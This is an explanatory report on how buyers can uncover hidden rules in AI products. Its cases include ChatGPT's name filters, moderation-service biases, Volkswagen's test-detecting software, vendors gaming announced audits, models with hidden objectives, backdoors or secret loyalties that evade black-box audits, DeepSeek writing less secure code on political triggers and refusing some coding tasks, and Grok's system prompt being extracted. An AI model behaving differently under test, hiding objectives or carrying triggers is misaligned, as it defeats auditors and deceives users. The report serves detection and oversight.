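Ars Technica found that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's programming interface or in its Playground, a website where developers try out its models. If OpenAI had trained the model to avoid these names, the same model should have avoided them there too. A different model version or system prompt could also explain the difference, but neither would explain the erased text.

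As controls, the reporter also tried the names of other writers cited in the same copyright lawsuit as Turley and Zittrain, and that of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation. None caused errors, so the list evidently did not cover everyone involved in a legal dispute with the company.

*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (The New York Times, 2024) reports that ChatGPT, when asked about the block, replied that it could normally mention any name. A model has no direct information about a filter that acts on its output, so its denial is not evidence that no filter exists.

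404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the chat ended if "David Mayer" appeared anywhere in the prompt. That doesn't show whether the filter checked the prompt or the answer, because ChatGPT often repeats a name from the question. Two further prompts would help to separate these:

- Ask which Australian mayor threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023, without naming Hood. If the answer breaks off at the name, there is a filter on the output.
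- Include Hood's name, but ask for a reply of only "yes." If the chat still ends, there is probably a filter on the input too.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI first said ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said "one of our tools mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and it removed that block by early December. The other five names still stopped ChatGPT, and the company would not discuss individual cases.

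The reasons for some of the blocks are easy to guess. Hood had threatened to sue after ChatGPT generated a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. ChatGPT had also generated a false story about a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about how to make OpenAI delete personal data. But Zittrain said he had never asked for a block, and nobody seemed to know why Faber was on the list.

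Ars Technica traced the filter to the settlement of Hood's complaint in April 2023. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that this was still speculation, and the Ars Technica reporter defended the explanation in the comments. There is strong evidence that the filter existed, but weaker evidence for why it contained each name. OpenAI referred to a "tool", so it is also unclear whether a person typed in every name.

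The block on Hood's name had been in place for about a year and a half. Ars Technica and a Techdirt reader had both come across it in mid-2023, but it attracted wide attention only when users found that a much more common name was also blocked.

A company considering ChatGPT for its staff would have missed the rule if it had tested only the API. If it planned to use ChatGPT to write to customers, it could have tested for the rule with little effort by asking the chat product to repeat lists of their names. With 10,000 customers and one blocked name, lists of 200 would take 50 messages, and repeatedly halving the list that failed would find the name in at most eight more.

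### What moderation services flag

Websites that let people post comments often buy a moderation service to check them. The website sends each comment to the service, which returns scores for categories such as hate or insults. The website usually sets the threshold score for hiding a comment.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five such services between March and August 2024. Four came from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the fifth was Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The researchers used four collections of posts that people had labelled as hateful or harmless, with equal numbers of each.

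Results for two of the collections show how much the errors depend on the kind of post. HateXplain contains short posts by real people, often with explicit abuse. ToxiGen is partly machine-generated and contains subtler statements about groups, usually without slurs.

| Service | HateXplain: harmless posts flagged | HateXplain: hateful posts missed | ToxiGen: harmless posts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful posts missed |
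|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 7% | 52% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 39% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 16% | 64% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 6% | 33% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 1% | 75% |

All five flagged many harmless HateXplain posts and missed many hateful ToxiGen posts, as one would expect if they relied heavily on individual words.

The errors were worst for posts about certain groups. Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 posts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of those 200. Its highest false-positive rate for any group was 99%.

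Some of these errors may come from thresholds. Perspective missed 75% of ToxiGen's hateful posts, but its AUC was 0.83, so it usually scored a hateful post higher than a harmless one, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful posts. The choice of categories can also cause errors. Google's service also scores neutral topics, including "Religion & belief" and "Health," so a website that hid anything with a high score in any category would hide harmless posts about synagogues. Hartmann and colleagues tried several configurations and still found high error rates for Google.

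### Word rules or learned associations?

To test the effect of particular words, the researchers replaced 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for a dominant group. One pair was "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great." They built about 25,700 pairs from simple templates and another 9,200 from HateXplain posts.

Most of the differences were modest. In one illustration, "Being Muslim is fun" scored an average of 0.42 across the five services, and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. The average difference for "gay" was much larger, at 0.24. A rule that flagged every post containing "Muslim" would have produced a much bigger gap.

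But averages can hide a rule. A difference of 0.24 could mean that "gay" raised every score by about that much, or that it raised a quarter of the scores from nearly 0 to nearly 1 and did not change the rest. An average over five services could also hide a strict rule in one of them. A buyer should look at the individual pairs for each service.

The researchers also used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to a wrong result. SHAP hides different combinations of words, sends the text again each time and calculates how much the score changes on average when a given word is present. Words such as "gay" and "jews" made harmless posts more likely to be flagged, while words such as "lucky" and "health" made hateful posts less likely to be.

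The effect of "lucky" is the best evidence for learned associations. Someone might put "gay" on a list of suspicious words, but it is hard to imagine anyone writing a rule that rates hateful posts as more acceptable when they contain "lucky." A model could easily learn that pattern from training data in which the word appears mostly in friendly posts. The services may also have had short lists of banned slurs, but this audit was not designed to detect them separately.

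### Newer services and an undocumented limit

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four newer moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. People from the targeted communities had judged whether each use was hostile or "reclaimed," meaning that a member of the group was using the slur with pride or affection. The researchers also tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best available.

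One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of a slur. A rule against specific words could produce this result, but so could training, and WildGuard is a trained language model. The slurs may not be the cause, because every post contained one and WildGuard's makers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots. Sending the same posts with the slur replaced by "friend" would show whether the slur made a difference.

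The other systems did better, but none reliably agreed with the human judges. Chance and Chang point out that what happens to a reclaimed post depends largely on which vendor a platform uses. They added a sentence to the written policy of ShieldGemma, Google's system, saying that reclaimed language was allowed. This lowered the estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for hostile ones. A buyer who asks for fewer false alarms should check how much more abuse gets through.

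Perspective had a different kind of undisclosed rule. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and its published documentation didn't mention this. A text that opened with a few harmless sentences could therefore contain abuse that didn't affect its score.

A buyer could have found this limit by sending two long posts that differed only at the end, one polite and one abusive, and getting identical scores. The buyer could then have located the cut-off by bisection, replacing everything after a chosen point with insults, checking whether the score changed, and halving the search range each time. This takes at most 11 queries for a 2,000-character post. Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026, so many websites now have to choose a replacement and could run this test on it.

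### A test that a platform could copy

A platform can start with a list of about 60 sensitive words that its users have good reasons to write, including religions, nationalities, sexual orientations, medical terms and place names such as Essex. For each word, the platform writes five harmless sentences and a matching version of each with a neutral word, such as "My Muslim neighbour baked a cake" and "My tall neighbour baked a cake." Sending all 600 messages would have cost less than a dollar on any of the five services at the 2024 prices that Hartmann and colleagues list.

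If a service flags a word in all five sentences and never flags the neutral version, the platform should try the plural, remove the spaces and put the word inside a longer one. Abrupt changes in what the service flags between such similar spellings suggest a word list rather than a learned association. The platform should also test hateful posts that contain no sensitive words, because a service that flags nothing would make no errors on the harmless sentences.

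The platform should send a sample of the messages through every interface that the vendor offers, such as the chat window, the programming interface and any developer website. For a chat product, the differences might mean the following:

| Chat window | Programming interface | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks off or erases its answer | Answers normally | A filter in the chat product |
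| Refuses in ordinary text | Answers normally | A system prompt or a different model version |
| Refuses in ordinary text | Refuses in a similar way | The model's training, or instructions common to both |
| Shows an error | Returns an error | A filter common to both |

The platform should run the full test on the interface its users will have and save the complete raw replies with the date and model version. It can then compare later replies with these if the vendor makes blocked and ordinary results look the same. Some services don't identify the exact version. OpenAI's moderation service, for instance, uses the name "omni-moderation-latest," and the model behind that name can change. The platform should therefore resend the 600 messages from time to time, even if the vendor hasn't announced an update.

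## Products that behave differently under test

Resending old test messages is useful only if the service handles them like any others. Volkswagen sold hundreds of thousands of diesel cars that behaved differently when tested. The cars contained no AI, but their engine software had an undisclosed rule that recognised the official emissions test and kept the pollution controls fully on only during the test.

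Regulators test a car on rollers in a laboratory, where it follows a published schedule of speeds. The main US schedule lasts 31 minutes and covers 11 miles, as Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It*. Because the schedule is published, independent laboratories can repeat the test, but manufacturers also know how fast the car will be going at every second.

### The gap between laboratory and road

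The discovery came from a project meant to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the emissions research centre at West Virginia University. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired the centre to test three diesel cars sold in the United States. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,000.

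In spring 2013 the researchers fitted the cars with a portable instrument and drove them on highways, city streets and a mountain road in California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) identifies the cars only by letter. West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *WVU Researchers Help Bust Volkswagen for Pollution Violations* lists them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that the two worst were the Volkswagens. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

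| Car | Official test in the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A (Volkswagen) | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Vehicle B (Volkswagen) | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Vehicle C (BMW) | not tested there | at or below the limit, except on the mountain road (about 10 times) |

On the road, Vehicle A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much as it had in the laboratory.

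The researchers could rule out several ordinary explanations. They ran the portable instrument beside the laboratory's own equipment during Vehicle B's official test, and the nitrogen oxide readings differed by less than 20%. None of the cars showed a fault code. The road trips started with a warm engine, which should have lowered emissions, because pollution controls work poorly until they heat up. The BMW, also a diesel, stayed within the limit on most of the same roads, so it served as a rough control.

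The road tests differed from the laboratory tests in speed, slope, temperature and steering all at once, so comparing them couldn't show which differences mattered. Vehicle B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, but it met the limit on flat stretches of highway under cruise control. Bad engineering could have produced much of this pattern. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars.

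### What identified the rule

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then took over the investigation. Volkswagen began a voluntary recall in December 2014, but The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016), a summary of the charges, reports that a software update that year made the cars better at recognising a test. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen's engineers admitted that the cars behaved differently under test. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* attributes the admission to the agencies' demand for an explanation. The initial allegations covered about 482,000 cars, which emitted up to 40 times the limit.

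Road tests found the gap between laboratory and road emissions, and a confession identified its cause. Contag and colleagues later found the code. They collected 926 versions of the engine software, mostly from a Volkswagen website for repair shops and from car enthusiasts, and found a potential test-recognition rule in 406 of them. The software's documentation called this rule the "acoustic condition."

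The software treated each drive as a test until something ruled that out. For each official test it stored a lower and an upper limit on the distance $d$ that a car should have covered after $t$ seconds, and it kept checking whether

$$d_{\text{lower}}(t) \le d(t) \le d_{\text{upper}}(t).$$

If the limits for one test after ten minutes were 5 and 7 km, a car that had covered 9 km could not be taking that test. Once a car had gone outside the limits for every stored test, the software switched to its dirtier mode. A version from December 2014 had ten sets of limits. For three of them, turning the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second also ruled out a test, because a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

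Only tests that departed from the official one would have exposed this rule, and regulators soon started running them. In a letter to Volkswagen, CARB (2015) reported that non-standard driving cycles had revealed the same behaviour in two larger models. In September 2015, the EPA added screening for such software to its own checks (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*).

Responsibility is also hard to assign in this case. Bosch made the engine computer and wrote its code, while carmakers chose the values the code used. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch created the rule and Volkswagen enabled it. Volkswagen was the deployer, and the rule was closer to a customer setting that regulators and drivers didn't know about.

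US law already required carmakers to disclose and justify every device that adjusted the emissions controls based on speed, temperature or similar readings, as set out in Volkswagen's plea agreement with the Justice Department. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, as the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports.

An ordinary driver had no way to find the rule, but a company buying a thousand of these cars could have paid for the same road test. The affected models had been on sale for about four years before anyone paid for one.

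### Demonstration accounts

An AI vendor would have a simpler way to detect tests than the distance curves Volkswagen used to recognize emissions tests. Its system already labels trial accounts, so a rule could apply only to the other accounts. Tests sent through a live account can also be conspicuous. Forty job applications would look like a test if they arrived within ten minutes from one network address and were identical except for one answer.

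The hiring, lending and moderation cases contain no proven example of a vendor designing a product to behave differently under test. Most differences between a demonstration and the live service probably have ordinary causes, such as an older version of the model, missing customer settings or a test environment that skips the first screen. The buyer doesn't need to know the cause to find the difference.

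The simplest check is to send the same applications to both the demonstration account and the live service. Suppose a buyer on a short pilot takes 20 applications that the live service has already decided and submits them again through the demonstration account. Eight get a different result, and the live service is stricter each time. If neither account were generally stricter, the probability of all eight differences going in the same direction would be about 0.008 by the sign test.

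The buyer should then compare the two accounts' settings, since a cut-off that exists only in the live account would explain the difference in behavior. If the settings match, the buyer should ask the vendor for an explanation.

### Why an announced audit can mislead

Regulators often have to tell a company before they audit it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies what a dishonest company could do with that warning. In the paper's model, the company recognises all the auditor's queries, works out its real answers and changes as few as possible to make two groups' selection rates equal. Its other users keep getting the real answers.

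For example, an auditor sends a screener applications from 500 men and 500 women. The screener would normally advance 250 of the men and 150 of the women. The vendor changes 100 of the women's rejections to "advance," and the gap disappears from the audit results.

An auditor who knows the right answers independently may still catch this. Suppose the auditor knows from later job performance which of the 1,000 were qualified, and an honest screener usually misjudges about 150. If the 100 women were unqualified, the changes raise the errors to 250, which looks suspicious. If they were qualified and the screener had been rejecting them unfairly, the errors fall to 50, and the false answers look both fair and unusually accurate.

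This second outcome is the method's main weakness. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove a version of it, in which the auditor cannot detect the manipulation this way when the correct answers show no gap between the groups. They also prove that the company can always pass if it knows what the auditor expects, because it can choose fair answers that match those expectations. A public dataset is therefore a poor choice, and the buyer should not show the vendor its answer key.

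In experiments on employment data from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the auditor's labelled examples increased from 100 to 5,000, the gap that a company could hide shrank to zero in only one of the four cases shown, which was judging whether someone in a photograph was smiling. That task is easy, so models that haven't been manipulated make few errors and the auditor can be strict. Hiring is much less clear-cut, so the auditor has to allow for many honest disagreements and will miss some dishonest ones as a result.

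A deployer can do better than the auditor in this theory because its own live account is full of the company's unmanipulated answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe access to such answers as ideal but unrealistic. The deployer can mix some past applications from its account into the audit and check whether the product gives the same answers as before.

### Repeated pairs in live traffic

A single audit is also weak evidence of how the product will behave next month. The deployer can keep sending paired tests through the live service, perhaps two pairs a week, mixed in with real applications. Each pair should have new names and a new work history, and the two applications should arrive some hours apart in random order. The deployer needs to keep its own list of the test applications outside the product so that nobody invites a fictitious applicant to an interview.

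*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also recommends testing language models with prompts that look like ordinary user traffic. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could spot the tests and send them to the model it claims to provide.

A fixed set of old inputs, like the platform's 600 messages, is still worth resending every month. If a deterministic product answers even one of them differently, something has changed. That may only be the date, since an applicant who was 51 in the first test could be 52 in the second and reach an age cut-off. The fixed set becomes easier to recognise each time, so it should supplement rather than replace the fresh pairs.

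### Has the vendor changed the model?

Language models often word the same answer differently, so a buyer can't simply look for changes. *You've Changed* (2025) compares features of old and new text with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For a feature such as answer length, let $F_{\text{old}}(x)$ be the share of old answers with at most $x$ words and $F_{\text{new}}(x)$ the same share for new ones. The test uses the largest gap between them:

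$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)|.$$

With 200 answers from each period, a gap above about 0.136 is significant at the 5% level. If 50% of the old answers and 65% of the new ones have at most 80 words, the gap is at least 0.15 and the product has probably changed. The buyer needs only the saved answers for this test, not the model.

Detection is harder when a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model and bills them all as the expensive one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that when 20% of the answers came from a substitute model, an earlier statistical test detected the substitution barely more often than it raised false alarms. Honest providers can also run the same model in ways that change its text, which can cause false alarms.

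TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to solve both problems. The buyer runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each of the provider's answers would be if that copy had written it. An honest provider's settings tend to raise or lower the surprise of all the answers together, so the method adjusts for that shift. It then counts the answers that are still too surprising by more than three standard deviations. If there are more of these than honest settings normally produce, the buyer has evidence of a substituted model.

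One check takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in fees. Across 26 providers that the company considered honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, the method never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests.

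This kind of check has two limits for someone looking for undisclosed rules. It requires the advertised model's weights, so it works only for open-weight models. It is also designed to treat a provider's default system prompt as legitimate variation. If a vendor added an instruction never to discuss refunds, the method would report nothing wrong if it worked as intended.

### Conditional behaviour trained into a model

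Training can also make the model itself behave differently in certain situations. In the blind auditing game mentioned earlier, run by Marks and colleagues (2025), neither team knew the model's hidden objective in advance. The team with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the team with only query access did not. Lamerton and Roger (2026) add in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that tools for reading a model's internals could recover the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

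AuditBench, the newer set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, shows that some behaviours are much easier to find than others. Flattery and self-promotion appear in ordinary replies, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that an automated investigator reliably found them just by chatting with the models. It identified a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64 runs, but in 41 when it could also read transcripts from Petri, a program that turns short instructions into long test conversations. For a behaviour about animal welfare, however, adding Petri transcripts reduced its successes from 60 runs to 37.

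Petri's standard instructions mostly describe dramatic scenarios such as sabotage, which may be why they helped with some behaviours and not others. A buyer of a customer service assistant would do better with conversations based on its own customers. The investigator also sometimes found the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion, so a person should read the suspicious transcripts.

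Rules with very narrow triggers are even harder to detect. Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits mostly missed a hidden loyalty that appeared only in particular circumstances.

### Irrelevant words that changed DeepSeek's code

A trigger can be unintentional. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a large paired test of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released that January. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in findings about insecure code.

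Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. The versions differed only in whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent every combination five times, 30,250 prompts in all, and a language model rated the security of the answers. Serious vulnerabilities appeared in 19% of the answers with no added context and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet.

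CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but in absolute terms it is eight percentage points, or 68 bad answers out of 250 instead of about 48. If the context made no difference, a gap that large would still arise by chance about 3% of the time, so three or four such results among 120 contexts would be unsurprising. The pattern is more convincing than this one example. Mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, each led to significantly less secure code, whereas chance results would be just as likely for unrelated contexts such as American retailers.

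CrowdStrike compared the rater's judgements with a person's on 85 answers, and they agreed 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable. But the rater could still have produced part of the difference if it was harsher on code that mentioned Tibet. CrowdStrike could have settled this by having a person rate a few hundred of the answers with the political words hidden.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning. Like other trained refusals in Chinese models, these could not have come from an outside filter, because CrowdStrike ran the model directly instead of using DeepSeek's service. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anyone trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association affected the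 code it wrote.

This matters to deployers because they routinely put their name, industry and location in the system prompt. A buyer can run its own tasks with and without those details and compare the results. But the buyer needs roughly 400 answers with each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%.

### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some triggers cannot be found by any practical test. Its example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key and, for a fee, tells applicants how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model approves them.

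The construction uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks the small details of an application for a hidden, valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the outcome the company wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally.

Let $h$ be the honest model and $\tilde{h}$ the altered one, each answering 1 or −1. The theorem has two parts:

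- Anyone with the key can take any input $x$ and quickly find a very similar input $x'$ for which $\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$.
- Without the key, no efficient algorithm that can query both models has a realistic chance of finding even one input where $h(x) \ne \tilde{h}(x)$.

The second part assumes that nobody can forge the signatures and that the tester has realistic computing power. It covers only testers who send queries. A separate result covers testers who can also see the weights and training data, but only for certain simple kinds of model. That result also requires the trainer to control the random numbers used in training, and it assumes that other mathematical problems are hard to solve.

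Unlike the theorem's backdoor, which must almost never go off by accident, an ordinary business rule has to act on applicants who have never heard of a key. A rule that rejects people with employment gaps is useful to whoever wrote it only because such applicants are common. Sending the invented screener just 19 random applications gave a 95% chance of triggering its gap rule.

A rule can be hard to find even without cryptography. If it required a particular answer to each of 12 yes/no questions, a tester choosing answers at random would need about 12,300 applications for a 95% chance of triggering it. But anyone who read the code would see it at once. Someone reading the code could also find a signature check, because the theorem about queries only covers testing from the outside.

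Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a buyer worried about a real backdoor interfere with the trigger instead of searching for it. They analyse a method that adds random noise to each input before the model receives it. A bank could try something similar by rounding every requested loan to the nearest $100, which would destroy a signature hidden in the last two digits. This works only if the bank correctly guesses how large the secret changes are. A vendor that knew about the rounding could hide its signature somewhere else.

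## What a contract can make a vendor disclose

When testing can't find a rule, a buyer can try to make the vendor disclose it. Disclosure also helps with rules that testing does find, because tests often don't show why a product behaves as it does. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reported differences in what language models refused to write but could not determine the causes. The Board warns that the models' own plausible-sounding reasons may mislead users further.

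The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, has a standard contract clause for language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, that requires vendors to disclose some information. GSA published two drafts in 2026 before the final version took effect on 19 October.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applied to all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities." According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it would have required vendors to disclose every AI system they used on the contract and any modification made to comply with foreign or commercial regulatory frameworks. For example, vendors would have had to disclose a filter added to satisfy European law.

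Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* explains that the March draft would also have barred a vendor from refusing to produce an output because of its own discretionary policies. A standing instruction never to discuss some lawful topic would probably have broken this term even if the vendor had disclosed it to the government.

In June, GSA narrowed the clause to language models that process government data. It therefore no longer covered a résumé screener that doesn't use a language model, or any age limit in that screener's code. But the June draft defined a language model broadly, to include the environment in which the model is "configured, deployed, operated, monitored," according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley. That definition would cover filters as well as the model. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the June draft also barred vendors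 from building in ideological judgments through training data, system prompts or configuration.

The final clause dropped that ban, according to Will's (2026) FedScoop article *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | AI in general | Language models that process government data | Language models bought by the government that process its data |
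| Ideological judgments | Banned | Banned, including in system prompts | No ban, but reasonable efforts to give accurate and objective answers |
| Suspension by the government | If the vendor broke the principles on bias | Until the vendor fixed the problem | At any time |
| Access to a replacement model before a switch | A heavier duty than in June | Reasonable efforts, for 30 or 15 days | Reasonable efforts, for 30 or 15 days |

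GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulation before formally amending it. A deviation stays in effect until GSA rescinds it or adds it to the regulation (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*).

### The White House policy behind it

Two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, shaped the clause. One of them, M-25-22 from April 2025, sets general rules for buying AI, including protection of government data and a preference for American products. The March draft took its definition of American AI from this memorandum.

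M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out an executive order against "woke AI." The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order lets vendors meet the second principle partly by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and directs agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Under M-26-04, agencies must at least obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. None of these necessarily lists a filter or threshold. An acceptable use policy, for example, lists what customers may not do, which is different from what the product will block.

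### What the final clause requires

The final clause lets the government run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, adds that the government may run its own benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users, and that the vendor must make best efforts to supply the tools for this. Testing the deployed system is the most useful part for finding hidden rules, because a demonstration account may behave differently from the live service. The June draft would also have let the government test without warning and keep its benchmarks secret, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

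A vendor must report a material change within seven days of identifying it if the change materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness. The notice may therefore arrive after the change has already affected users.

A vendor may be able to add an undisclosed rule without giving any notice. For example, adding 50 words to a blocklist strengthens the guardrails, so the vendor has to report the change only if it also makes the product materially worse or more biased. A vendor that never measures the effect will not identify either problem. A private buyer should ask for notice of every rule change, whether it loosens or tightens the product's restrictions.

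The clause also requires a summary of what the system did with a request, including its intermediate steps, the model it chose, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. The summary covers only what the system performs and records. If a filter deletes an answer without logging it, the summary won't include the deletion. Kula's software, by contrast, records the name of the form rule behind each rejection, and a buyer can ask other vendors to do the same.

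Before a vendor retires or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to offer the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. This gives the buyer time to send its saved test messages to both. A buyer that usually sends two new pairs of applications a week would test only about four pairs in 15 days. Even if the results differed in the same direction for all four, the sign test would give a probability of 0.125, which is weak evidence. Six such pairs would give 0.03, so the buyer needs to test faster during this period.

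A vendor that builds on another company's model and does not control the timing must pass on that company's notice within five business days. In Zava's example, Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a Claude model on 30 November. A vendor that waited the full five business days would have given its customer 54 days' notice instead of 61.

Neither Zava nor Will mentions a duty to hand over the system prompt or a list of filters. The government can still request documentation and testing methods related to "unbiased AI principles," and an agency could argue that this request covers the system prompt, since the executive order names the prompt as a form of disclosure. The vendor must also provide guidance and documentation when compliance depends on how the product is configured, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. That could help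 an agency tell its own settings from the vendor's rules.

### What vendors and critics argued

Vendors objected that they couldn't disclose information they didn't have. A company that resells or adapts another company's model may never have seen the model's system prompt or training data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argues that contractors cannot force model makers to reveal intermediate steps. The software industry group BSA wanted the clause limited largely to companies that develop the models, arguing that service providers probably couldn't comply. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) raises similar concerns for small vendors and objects to the wording on "material change."

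A company that wraps a language model in its own software can disclose the prompt, blocklist and cut-offs it added, even though it may not be able to describe the model's other rules. If nobody in the supply chain can describe those, the buyer should learn that before signing.

GSA first proposed to solve the problem by extending the duties to every company in the supply chain, including those with no government contract, as *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes. In the final version, the duties reach only subcontractors that handle government data. This follows a principle Nvidia had urged, that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship." The principle makes sense for protecting data but less for finding rules, because a developer could train a restriction into a model and publish it without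 ever touching government data.

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics of the June draft, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the stronger protection for vendors' intellectual property but asked for further changes.

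Civil liberties groups worried about how officials would use the clause. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported tests for bias but told FedScoop that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the final clause to pressure a vendor, though less easily than before. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, called the original requirement unworkable.

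Vague terms also make it harder in practice to look for hidden rules. A vendor and an agency could argue for months about whether a system prompt is neutral, but they could much more easily settle whether the vendor supplied it.

### What Grok's published prompts left out

xAI's chatbot Grok shows how much a buyer could learn from a system prompt. In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. The users found this undisclosed rule with nothing more than black-box access, but they depended on the model repeating its instructions correctly.

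In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts on GitHub.

Publishing prompts let outsiders read instructions they would otherwise have had to guess. In July, the published prompt for Grok on X included a line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Anyone could see that xAI deleted the line after Grok praised Hitler in a series of posts.

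The line only partly explained the posts. xAI later attributed them to a change in code that ran before the model. For 16 hours, this code exposed Grok to extremist posts by X users and added outdated instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people. Publishing the file could not prevent this, because other code could still change what the model received.

That month, Grok 4 also sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison looked at the system prompt and found no instruction to do this. His best guess was that the model knew xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. If so, nobody had written a rule, and a complete list of prompts would not have revealed the behaviour.

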